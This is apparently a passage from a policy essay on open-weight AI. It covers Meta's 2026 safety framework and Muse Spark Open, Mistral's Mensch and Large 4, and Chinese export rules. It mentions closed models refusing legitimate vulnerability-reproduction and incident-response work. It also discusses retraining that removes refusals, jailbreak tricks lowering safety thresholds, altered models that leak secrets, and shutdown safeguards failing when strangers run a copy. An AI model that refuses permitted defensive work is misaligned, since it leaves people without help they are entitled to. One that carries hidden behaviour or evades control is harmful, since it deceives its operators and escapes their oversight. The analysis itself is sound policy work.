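Meta had rewritten its safety framework in April 2026, the week it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* added loss of control to the existing categories of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It also changed what each risk rating leads to:

| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
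| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

The new labels sound much softer, but the old rules also let Meta release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. The test for high risk became stricter. A model now meets it if releasing the model could "substantially contribute to" a catastrophe, so it need only be a material factor. More models should therefore be rated high risk, but that rating no longer carries a presumption against release. Meta also closed the loophole for companies that trail their rivals. The framework now covers any new model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and any likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in one of the dangerous areas.

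Meta first rates a model's risk without its safeguards. If Meta might publish the weights, its testers must assume that other people will retrain the model, so they train it further on the dangerous subject themselves to find out the most it could do. They must also judge the safeguards against an attacker who can retrain the model. Meta can release a model rated high-risk only if the safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower under those conditions.

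That standard is hard for open-weight models to meet, and they are most likely to meet it if they never had the dangerous ability.

Some of the thresholds are precise. In cybersecurity, Meta gives the model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and cannot deploy it until it has been tested on harder tasks, such as breaking into a defended network of several machines.

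Meta's example thresholds for biological risk are less reassuring. In its example, a risky model with added safeguards should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of requests related to biological weapons. The threshold falls to 40% when testers use typical tricks to get round the safeguards, so a model could meet it and still give unsafe answers to more than half of the dangerous requests. Meta says it may set higher thresholds for more capable models, and it would surely need to do so for a model whose weights it publishes.

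Meta runs further loss-of-control tests on any model that can reliably complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. It thinks loss of control is about equally likely however it deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it. If so, keeping weights closed does little to prevent loss of control, and the case for withholding them depends on the risk of misuse.

Meta also promised a public safety report for each release of a frontier model, and an updated report if it later opens a closed model. This addresses a failing, since Meta published its most advanced Llama models in 2025 without an assessment. But Meta writes these rules itself, and it refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice. The April text gives the final decision on a release to the chief AI officer, Wang, or to the director of alignment and risk, who works under him. Wang is also responsible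 for making Meta competitive.

In his August essay, Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how to deploy superintelligence. Meta is therefore giving its independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He urges other labs to do something similar. The board could be an obstacle to a careless release, particularly if its members take advice from outside experts, but Zuckerberg does not say whether it can block a release that fails the review. He also acknowledges that Meta is "founder-controlled", which means he has the votes to choose the directors.

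### Muse Spark Open

On the day of the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) describes as open source. At 30 billion parameters, the model was small, so its release did little to show how Meta would treat a large one. In September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

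On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model designed for coding and long autonomous tasks. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model can run on two Apple desktop computers. A person with that equipment at home can therefore use it where nobody else can watch or interfere.

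Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats the release as a change of direction. The conditions include a licence with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", which let many but not all developers use the model for free. The model therefore does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

Meta's announcement is brief on safety. Meta says that it gave the model extra safety training because open weights raise their own concerns, and that the results show strong safeguards across the risks it measured. It also says the model met the release thresholds in the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The framework's name has changed since April, so its exact requirements may have changed too. Meta refers readers to a separate model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".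 It did not say whether the board had reviewed the release.

By the time the full report came out, people had been downloading the weights since October, so outsiders who found a mistake in the report could no longer do anything about the weights. Given what Wang had said about biological risk, the most useful thing Meta could have put in the announcement was how it had rated the model before adding safeguards. If Muse Spark Open never had the dangerous knowledge, removing the refusals cannot bring it out. But if it has the knowledge and the extra training only taught it to refuse, its safety depends on how well that training survives fine-tuning by strangers.

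### Which models Meta opens

Zuckerberg's beliefs have changed very little since 2024. He still thinks that systems are safer when many people can inspect them, that well-equipped defenders will outmatch attackers, and that secrecy would hurt the United States more than it would hurt China. He is now much more confident that superintelligence is coming, and he takes this as a further reason to spread AI widely.

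Meta launched its Llama models by publishing their weights. With Muse, it opened a small model first, then a large one six months after the original Muse Spark, and kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed. This doesn't contradict Zuckerberg's essay, because he never said in it that everyone must have the weights of every model. But Meta's policy now looks much more like OpenAI's, which is to sell its strongest models as a service and publish weaker ones, than like its own in 2023.

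Wang's statement and the framework's extra tests for open weights suggest that fear of misuse plays some part in these choices, but it is hard to say how much. A company that cared only about revenue could have made the same choices, since a lab's most capable model is usually both its most dangerous and its most valuable. Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead over competitors is "incredibly valuable", and a company that publishes its best weights gives that lead away. Meta would give clearer evidence of caution by publishing its strongest model after the tests had found it safe, or by withholding a weaker one that it had no commercial reason to protect.

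## Mistral's founders and the European case

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, dismisses catastrophic risk more bluntly than Zuckerberg does. He used to work at Google DeepMind, and his co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta. In May 2026 he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into the country's dependence on foreign technology. He said that working for large American companies had convinced all three founders that an oligopoly was forming in AI, and that they started Mistral to counter it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He described publishing weights as a way to decentralise the field and displace established companies, so by his own account openness was a competitive tactic as well as a belief from the start.

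### From myth to company goal

In 2024 Mensch told the *New York Times* that his rivals had a "very religious" fascination with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at every intellectual task. He said that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as a strong atheist he didn't believe in it. Hogg (2024) pointed out in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* that Mensch was also asking Europe for light regulation, which might explain some of his motivation.

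By January 2026, Mensch was calling AGI a "north star", a direction in which to keep improving a system, according to Global Advisors' *Quote*. He still doubted that one general system could solve a company's problems. That May, Mistral announced that it was working towards AGI. Mensch saw "absolutely no sense" in the idea of such a system running amok, because Mistral always deploys its models where it can unplug them (AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026)).

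He has changed his forecast a good deal without changing his view of the danger. In 2024 he dismissed the risk of losing control of AGI because he thought AGI was a myth. Now he is trying to build it, and his reassurance depends on somebody being able and willing to switch it off.

He does accept a milder version of the problem. In a September 2026 interview, he said that AI agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral gives its business customers tools to monitor their agents. In the same interview, he called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). Like LeCun, he treats misbehaving agents as a result of bad engineering, and Mistral has no plans to slow down.

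### The dangers Mensch takes seriously

Mensch made his best-known attack on warnings of catastrophe in an interview with *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter on 20 February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi. Sam Altman of OpenAI had just suggested an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear one, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recently published an essay on dangers including biological weapons. *Le Monde*'s article, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, quotes Mensch calling such warnings "mostly distraction tactics" and the extreme risks "still science fiction". He said the real near-term danger was "massive influence on how people think and how they vote", and that the tools for it belonged to the same people who were talking about extreme risks.

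Mensch had explained this fear to students a month earlier, in terms close to LeCun's. He said that Google already dominates how people find information, and that AI assistants will be far more influential because people empathise with them. He put the assistants' power at ten times that of social networks, which looks like a guess. If two companies owned the main sources of information, they would have "excessive power to control thought", according to École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026). The argument's strength is that it assumes no scientific breakthrough, only a company with a large enough market share and a reason to abuse it.

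Mensch also worries that people will lose skills. The encyclopaedia entry *Arthur Mensch* lists an interview headlined "Deskilling is the biggest AI risk". He told the parliamentary inquiry that people tend to be a little lazy and think less the more a machine does for them. Mistral has about ten designers working on how people interact with its systems, partly to keep users alert when they make decisions. Mensch advised the students to learn to work without a computer.

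Mensch's other fear is economic. He told the inquiry that AI could destroy jobs, set off a struggle over electricity and sharply increase Europe's trade deficit, all at once, and he called such a situation revolutionary. He expects severe disruption, but from markets and the owners of AI rather than from the machines.

Mensch's charge of diversion concerns only his rivals' motives, and none of this shows that the extreme risks are fictional. Mistral's models also do not do well against the danger he ranks highest. The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* reports that Estonian researchers tested how well 60 models filtered out Russian disinformation, and that Mistral's best came about 47th. Failing to filter a foreign state's propaganda is different from manipulating users on purpose, but either could sway an election.

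### Mythos and the French army's code

At the parliamentary hearing, Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, asked whether Anthropic's Mythos was as powerful as people said. Mensch replied that one American competitor was very good at "marketing de la peur", or fear marketing. He did not deny that models could find security flaws and propose ways to exploit them, but said this ability had been rising linearly and predictably for six months at every leading developer. He claimed that Mistral's own models could find all the flaws that people credited Mythos with finding.

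He then said that France could not contemplate letting Mythos scan its army's code, because the resulting dependence would be irreversible. Such a scan is also a security risk, because whoever runs it could learn where the army's software is weak. An open-weight model avoids this risk because the army can run it on its own machines.

Mensch's position is consistent if "extreme risks" means human extinction, and if cyberattacks are a serious but familiar problem that companies and states already manage. On this view, AI speeds up an old contest in which attackers and defenders get better tools at about the same time. Steady improvement gives defenders time to prepare, and Mythos is worrying mainly because a foreign company controls it. Mensch also said only that extreme risks were *still* science fiction, which leaves room for him to change his mind.

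But catastrophic risk also includes the collapse of vital systems, and someone who can use a model to attack a bank can presumably use one to attack a power grid. A predictable rise in such abilities is a reason to expect worse attacks. The warnings that Mensch dismissed in New Delhi also covered biological weapons, and engineers can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities as they fix a server's.

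He also gave too little support for his claim that Mistral could match Mythos. He cited no test, and a month later he wrote that Mistral did not yet have the best language models.

### Who can switch the model off

Mensch's case centres on AI sovereignty. In 2025 he warned Europeans about American companies "having the keys" to their models. His warning gained force in June 2026, when the American government issued an order against foreign use of Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic had to suspend both for nearly three weeks, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

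Mensch compares AI to energy. In a talk transcribed in RAISE Summit's *Who Controls AI?* (2026), he said that a country needs a secure, affordable and sustainable supply. In his view, it can import some of its AI, but it should also build and export enough to have leverage over its suppliers.

Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral's own use of AI costs the equivalent of 10% of its payroll, and that he expects the whole of Europe to reach that level in three to four years. He admitted that Mistral adopts the technology faster than others do, and an AI company's spending is a poor guide to what other kinds of business will spend. If Europe imported all its AI at that level, he said, the trade deficit would grow by about a trillion euros. Electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of running a model, so if Europe supplied just the power, the other 90% would go elsewhere. He thinks Europe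 has two years to act before richer American companies take up its spare electricity.

The argument also suits Mensch's business. He has warned companies that closed providers keep their data and compete with them, and Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, observes that this advice steers companies toward Mistral. Mensch holds that a warning is suspect when it serves the person giving it, and by that standard his own warnings about dependence are suspect too. The June suspension is better evidence because it happened regardless of his interests.

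It is evidence for open weights, but not specifically for European ones. A French bank that downloads a Chinese model can keep running it no matter what Beijing or Washington decides. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that Chinese models might face export controls in future and that someone could alter a model so that it leaked a company's secrets. Export controls could stop only later models from reaching Europe, because, as Stock said, once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". The possibility of an altered model is the stronger objection, since outsiders can't reliably rule out hidden behaviour from the weights alone. Mistral itself still depends on American chips and has American venture capital firms among its shareholders.

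Stock's selling point also weakens Mensch's reassurance about AGI. Mensch says that people can always unplug Mistral's models, and Stock says that nobody can cut off access to them. Both are true for a bank, because it can switch off its own copy and no foreign government can. But neither the bank nor Mistral can switch off a copy that a criminal is running, so unplugging is a safeguard only if whoever runs the copy is willing to do it.

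### Military AI

Mensch does not object to military uses of AI. In May 2026, after Pope Leo criticised AI in warfare, he answered that Europe's adversaries were already using it and that Europe needed its own capabilities to deter them (RTÉ's *Mistral CEO rejects Pope Leo's AI criticism* (2026)). He told the inquiry that the Russian army relied heavily on AI in its drones, and that France needed autonomous systems of its own. Defence accounts for 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue, from customers including the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg.

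Mensch also declines any say in how those customers use his products. Anthropic tried to stop the American government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, whereas Mensch asked AFP "who are we to tell soldiers" what they may do. He argues that an elected government has a democratic legitimacy that a software company lacks, so Mistral should explain how reliable its tools are and leave the decisions to the ministry.

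This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a few technology executives will decide how countries fight. It works best when the armed forces serve a democracy and act under laws that its citizens can change. Mensch accepts that Mistral is responsible for choosing whom it works with, but Mistral can't choose who downloads its weights.

### The AI Act and the code of practice

Mensch dislikes European regulation, mostly because there is so much of it. He told the inquiry that Mistral employs five people on compliance, an expense it can afford but a new company might not. He argued that rules meant to restrain American companies end up helping them, because they can bear the cost and have far more lobbyists in Brussels.

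The European Union's AI Act treats open models more leniently. Under Article 53, the basic duties of anyone who supplies a general-purpose model include preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies building on the model. Developers are exempt from this duty if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

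As Constantin notes, the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Even a developer that publishes the weights must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

Mistral's newest flagship model, Large 4, is very probably on the stricter side of the threshold. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for that hardware, together they would reach the threshold in about a month.

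Mistral had opposed rules of this kind. While governments were negotiating the Act in late 2023, Mensch argued that it should regulate the products people build with AI, not the underlying models. Mistral's adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a confidant of President Macron, also advocated for the company. France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for model developers instead of binding duties, but the final Act still regulated the models.

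When the EU published its voluntary code of practice in July 2025, Mistral said it would sign. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were on the first list of signatories that August. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

Under that chapter, developers of models with systemic risk must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Mensch has long worried about manipulation, but a company that shared his view of extreme risks would be unlikely to choose to spend money on all four. Mistral's commercial position better explains why it signed. The Act applies to Mistral whether it signs or not, and the code offers a simpler way to comply. Mistral also earns about 75% of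 its revenue in Europe, much of it from large companies and public bodies that care about compliance. Meta, which had a more detailed safety framework than Mistral, refused to sign. This evidence suggests that where a developer's customers are affects whether it accepts safety rules more than its leaders' fears do.

### Closed models and Large 4

Mistral has not always released its best models openly. Mistral Large, released in February 2024 alongside a partnership with Microsoft, was closed, and so was Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025. Critics accused the company of abandoning open source. Mensch denied this, but said that Mistral kept some trade secrets because they were part of what it offered customers, and premium closed models were one of its sources of revenue (Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*). He did not cite danger as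 a reason. He also said that openness helps Mistral recruit scientists who want to contribute to their field, so giving models away has commercial value too.

Large 4, Mistral's largest model, has a trillion parameters. The company released it as a public hosted preview on 6 October 2026 but held back the weights for about three weeks. During that time, security companies, vetted partners and public authorities tested a version with lighter moderation and greater hacking ability. That month, Mensch said Mistral was only months from catching up with the American leaders, and he played down apocalyptic risks (Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026)).

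Mistral promotes the model's skill at hacking as a benefit to defenders. The preview scored 82%, higher than any other model, on a test that requires reproducing a real flaw in open-source software and then fixing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. Anthropic's models also refused much of the response work after the July break-in at Hugging Face, so staff there switched to a Chinese open model. Defenders need to prove that a flaw is real before they repair it, but attackers also start by reproducing the flaws they want to exploit.

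Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October and reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it had measured in an open model. That figure applies to the model as released, before any fine-tuning to remove its refusals. Independent tests support the company's claims about the model's cybersecurity skills, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026).

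Stock called it the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but it scored 51% on the broader index that Mistral published with the weights. Two Chinese open-weight models, from Xiaomi and DeepSeek, scored 56% and 57%. Attackers who wanted a capable model that no one could withdraw could already download better ones.

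## The Chinese government's support for open source and its concern for control

The Chinese government could have kept DeepSeek and Xiaomi from publishing those models. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who edits the DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, points out that officials have legal and other means to block a release. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he concludes that whenever a leading model comes out, Beijing has not judged the risk unacceptable. Mostly company leaders argue for openness in the United States and France, while in China the head of state also argues for it and insists that AI stay under control.

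### "Open source and openness"

The phrase *kaiyuan kaifang*, "open source and openness", goes back to the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, which made it one of four basic principles. According to Webster, the phrase then meant open-source development in general and the sharing of advances between sectors. It could not have referred to open-weight language models, because Google researchers had only just published the paper that made them possible. The plan also applied the principle to technology exchange between civilian and military institutions. The principle was meant to spread useful technology through the country faster, whereas the free software movement aims to protect users from developers.

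The phrase took on its present meaning after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. That July, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China would "actively promote" open-source AI and share its advances, particularly with developing countries, as Seed Daily reported. A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy, a plan to spread AI through industry, public services and government. In it, the council encouraged universities to give students academic credit for open-source work and to count such work when assessing staff. It also called for Chinese open-source projects with international influence.

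Xi Jinping first attended the Shanghai conference in person on 17 July 2026. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, calls his address there Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in the first of his four points, which was about economic growth and industrial upgrading. He discussed safety separately, in his second point, and did not make LeCun and Zuckerberg's argument that openness makes AI safer.

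### What Beijing gains

China's most visible gain from open source is the adoption of its models. DeepSeek's release showed that China was not as far behind as many people had thought, and Alibaba's Qwen models then put Chinese technology into products around the world. Webster expects some companies that build on Qwen to also buy Chinese cloud services, and some of their goodwill to extend to China in general.

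Beijing also wants influence over how other countries use and govern AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes open models as a rare chance to make the world depend on Chinese technology while cheap, open American alternatives are scarce. Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. By the time of Xi's speech it existed in Shanghai, and Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* puts the number of founding members at 29. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years.

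For a government that cannot afford to train a leading model, this is a serious offer, and it partly addresses LeCun's worry about a few companies owning every assistant. But it brings only partial independence, because a country that wants the next model still needs Chinese companies to keep publishing. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina questions how far Beijing's respect for other cultures will extend. She cannot imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to reduce its dependence on Chinese models by building one on its own government data and minority languages.

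The third gain is resilience under American export controls. Chinese developers have too few advanced chips both to train new models and to serve everyone who wants to use existing ones. Foreigners who download the weights supply their own hardware, so a Chinese model can gain users without using the developer's chips. Publication also lets one Chinese laboratory build on another's expensive training run. Webster adds that cheap, capable open models put pressure on American companies' prices, which may appeal to Chinese leaders who resent the chip controls.

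The Chinese government can value these gains without believing that openness is right in itself, and all of them could shrink if China took a clear lead or obtained all the chips it wanted.

### Development and security

In 2014 Xi declared that development is the foundation of security and that security is a precondition of development. A central Chinese regulation on generative AI repeats the idea, committing the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". The doctrine allows for conflict between the two but contains no rule for choosing between them, so an official could cite it to defend or forbid a release.

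Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judged that Beijing was giving development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. The rhetoric has since changed. On 8 July 2026 Xi told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", a phrase that Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) treats as an escalation. Nine days later in Shanghai he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for constant improvement in measures "to forestall loss of control".

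Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches. She thinks they saw the dangers of advanced models as distant while Chinese models lagged behind, and began to take them more seriously as the gap closed. She is unsure whether the leaders' words will lead to action.

### What "control" means

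These statements are hard to interpret because their key terms have several meanings. Mandarin generally uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a promise of AI *anquan* can refer to a model that behaves well, a network that resists hackers or a political system that faces no threat. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in the DigiChina forum that "controllable" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

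The term "loss of control" (*shikong*) is closer to what Western safety researchers fear. Arcesati knows of no earlier time when Xi applied it specifically to AI, and she thinks it probably means systems that run amok. But she does not think the speech proves that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about alignment. The day before the speech, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal published an essay that used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

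In October 2026, a commerce ministry spokesperson referred to two kinds of control in the same set of answers, published by CCTV News as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson first uses *shikong* ("loss of control") for technology that escapes proper management and spreads to the wrong people, and a few answers later promises to keep AI itself under human control. Publishing a model's weights could immediately let the technology spread to the wrong people, but it would not necessarily put the AI beyond human control.

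Sheehan and Singer found that the wish to control politically sensitive content had been the main motive for China's binding AI regulations, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser ones. A Chinese developer can therefore face strict supervision of its chatbot's answers about politics but much lighter requirements concerning biological weapons.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, is the fullest official treatment of catastrophic risk. A technical standards body and a computer emergency response body published it, both under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. Experts from laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to it.

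Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open weights. It warns that a defect in a published model can spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals can more easily train their own "malicious models" from an open one. The proposed remedy is to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. It does nothing to stop criminals from training malicious models on purpose.

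The framework is more specific about weapons. It warns that terrorists could use AI systems, especially those that look up documents as they answer, to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It recommends leaving sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. Unlike trained refusals, this safeguard can survive fine-tuning, but it works less well if the model can search for the missing documents or a user can supply them.

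To prevent loss of control, the drafters want people to keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Like Mensch's unplugging argument, those devices have a weakness when strangers run the model.

The framework is not binding, but Chinese regulators often turn such documents into standards quickly. Ten days after publication, the standards body invited organisations to help draft a formal scheme for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at domestic regulators and developers, which makes it better evidence of official thinking than a diplomatic statement. However, it covers nearly thirty risks and does not show which ones the Party would make sacrifices to reduce.

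### China's AI safety institute

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association abroad as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. The association launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and gives foreign governments and researchers a Chinese partner to talk to. Unlike the British institute, whose staff test leading companies' models, it began without a central testing programme. Some of its members test models, but Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one.

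The association also has no power to stop a release. A developer with a dangerous model would have to worry about the Cyberspace Administration and, since October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce.

### What might make Beijing restrict open weights

Webster considers several developments that might lead Beijing to restrict open weights. He thinks the most popular theory, that open models will help dissidents threaten Party rule, is the least likely. Chinese internet users pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance before they can reach a large audience. Developers also train their models to observe political limits, and running the best models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. Fine-tuning can weaken the political training, so the argument depends mostly on surveillance. Surveillance is probably enough, since a dissident with an excellent chatbot still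 has to publish through a monitored platform.

Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger. A Chinese model that helped criminals cause a disaster could damage China's own systems and bring international blame, which Webster compares to the recriminations over Covid. But he expects the threshold to be high. China is already vulnerable to American espionage and sabotage, and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. Officials would have to believe that somebody had the motive and resources to attack China and lacked only a better open model. This argument weakens as AI agents carry out more of an attack themselves, because attackers then need less skill.

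The risk that open models could help people make biological or chemical weapons could also lead Chinese officials to reconsider their support for open release, perhaps after a laboratory demonstration. Webster points out that a ban would be only one possible response. Officials could instead require developers to filter training data or make models better at refusing dangerous requests, and might decide that this was enough even if foreign experts disagreed.

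He adds that Beijing has a reason to wait. Silicon Valley's consensus in August 2026 was that the best open Chinese models trailed the American leaders by about six months, so new dangers should appear in the United States first and give Chinese officials time to block the next release. Waiting is sensible for dangers that appear as soon as a model becomes capable enough. However, it does not protect against newly discovered ways to misuse models that Chinese companies have already published, and it stops working if China catches up.

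Other analysts disagree about how soon the Chinese government's concern for control will outweigh its support for open source. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that as open models come closer to posing the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release. Schaefer expects openness to continue for now, with more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. She also sees commercial pressure to close models, since each generation costs more to train. Arcesati thought in July that some restrictions might be coming, but could not tell whether officials were worried about misaligned AI or about losing valuable know-how.

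Webster himself warns against assuming that a crackdown is overdue. He recalls a professor who said that American scholars' long wait for China to democratise was like waiting for Godot.

### The October 2026 export rules

The government took its most important step so far on 16 October, when China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry proposed, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list. A requirement that companies register before they export a listed technology took effect immediately.

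Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, explained which large models the restrictions would cover. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, there are three numerical tests:

- training with more than 10²⁶ computing operations
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten in the world

The last could apply to a leading Chinese model even if it were small. Separate rules on data would ban the export of any large model trained on what China classifies as "core data" and restrict the export of any trained on "important data".

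The rules would favour open source. The commerce ministry says that a company publishing restricted AI technology as open source would receive an automatic licence and in most cases could export as soon as it reported. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry also offers easier exports to members of the Shanghai organisation, so the rules support China's diplomacy as well as its security.

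Yet a company that keeps a restricted model on its own servers and sells access through an app or an API would need no export licence. The draft therefore favours keeping these models closed, even though the government says it encourages openness. That makes sense as a way to keep control of the technology.

Safety is also part of the motive. The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. The ministry's spokesperson said that such tools could be used against critical infrastructure and defence systems, and warned about non-state groups obtaining them. This concern is close to Webster's second trigger. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Mythos had worried Beijing and also prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. But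 the draft also covers AI chip design and high-speed links for computing clusters, which have more to do with rivalry than with catastrophe, so both of Arcesati's explanations seem to be right.

Earlier, in July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. In September, China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

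So far the October rules have not stopped the releases. Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". This fits Schaefer's forecast of continued openness under closer supervision better than Witzke's. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is allowing releases to continue while making clear that it can stop them.

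### A policy with conditions

The Chinese state treats openness as a policy it can withdraw. It called openness a principle in its 2017 plan, and the policy has lasted nine years through a complete change in the technology, which suggests it is more than a passing tactic. But officials have consistently valued openness for what it brings China, and they now require companies to register before publishing their most capable models. The government currently approves these registrations automatically, but it can start to examine them later.

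If China stopped releasing models openly, foreign companies that had built on them would look elsewhere, and China would lose much of the influence it had gained through openness. Stopping would also not recall anything already published, which may be one reason the ministry exempts published technology. Beijing is therefore more likely to hold back a few of the strongest models than to end open release altogether.

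Officials will face their hardest decision when a Chinese developer wants to publish a general-purpose model that can hack as well as Mythos. The model would find vulnerabilities, which the draft restricts, and could write malicious code, which the draft bans. It could receive an automatic licence if officials apply the ban only to specialised hacking tools. But if they apply it to any model that can write malicious code, they could stop the open release of China's best models without passing another rule.

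## Chinese open-weight developers on openness and severe risk

Chinese companies decide for themselves what to publish, within the limits that officials set. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, and Moonshot AI and Z.AI are younger companies that raised part of their money from Alibaba and Tencent. They compete with one another and have no shared doctrine of openness.

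Developers earn nothing directly when people download their open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains that Chinese developers hope people who start with a free model will go on to buy other products, though it is unclear how well this will pay. Releasing models openly also gives a company's researchers standing in the global AI community. Once several companies had released strong models under permissive licences, their rivals came under pressure to follow. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, yet Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

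Open weights also help Chinese companies win foreign customers who won't send their data to a server in China. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, compared with 15.8% for American developers.

All of these reasons are stronger for a more capable model, which is also more useful to an attacker. Commercial interest alone therefore gives a company no reason to stop publishing models at any particular level of capability.

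### Liang Wenfeng on culture and restraint

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it, rarely speaks in public. He gave one of his fullest accounts of openness to a Chinese business outlet in July 2024, and an English version appears in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The interviewer asked how a company could protect itself if it gave away its inventions. Liang replied that closed source gives only a temporary advantage and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work.

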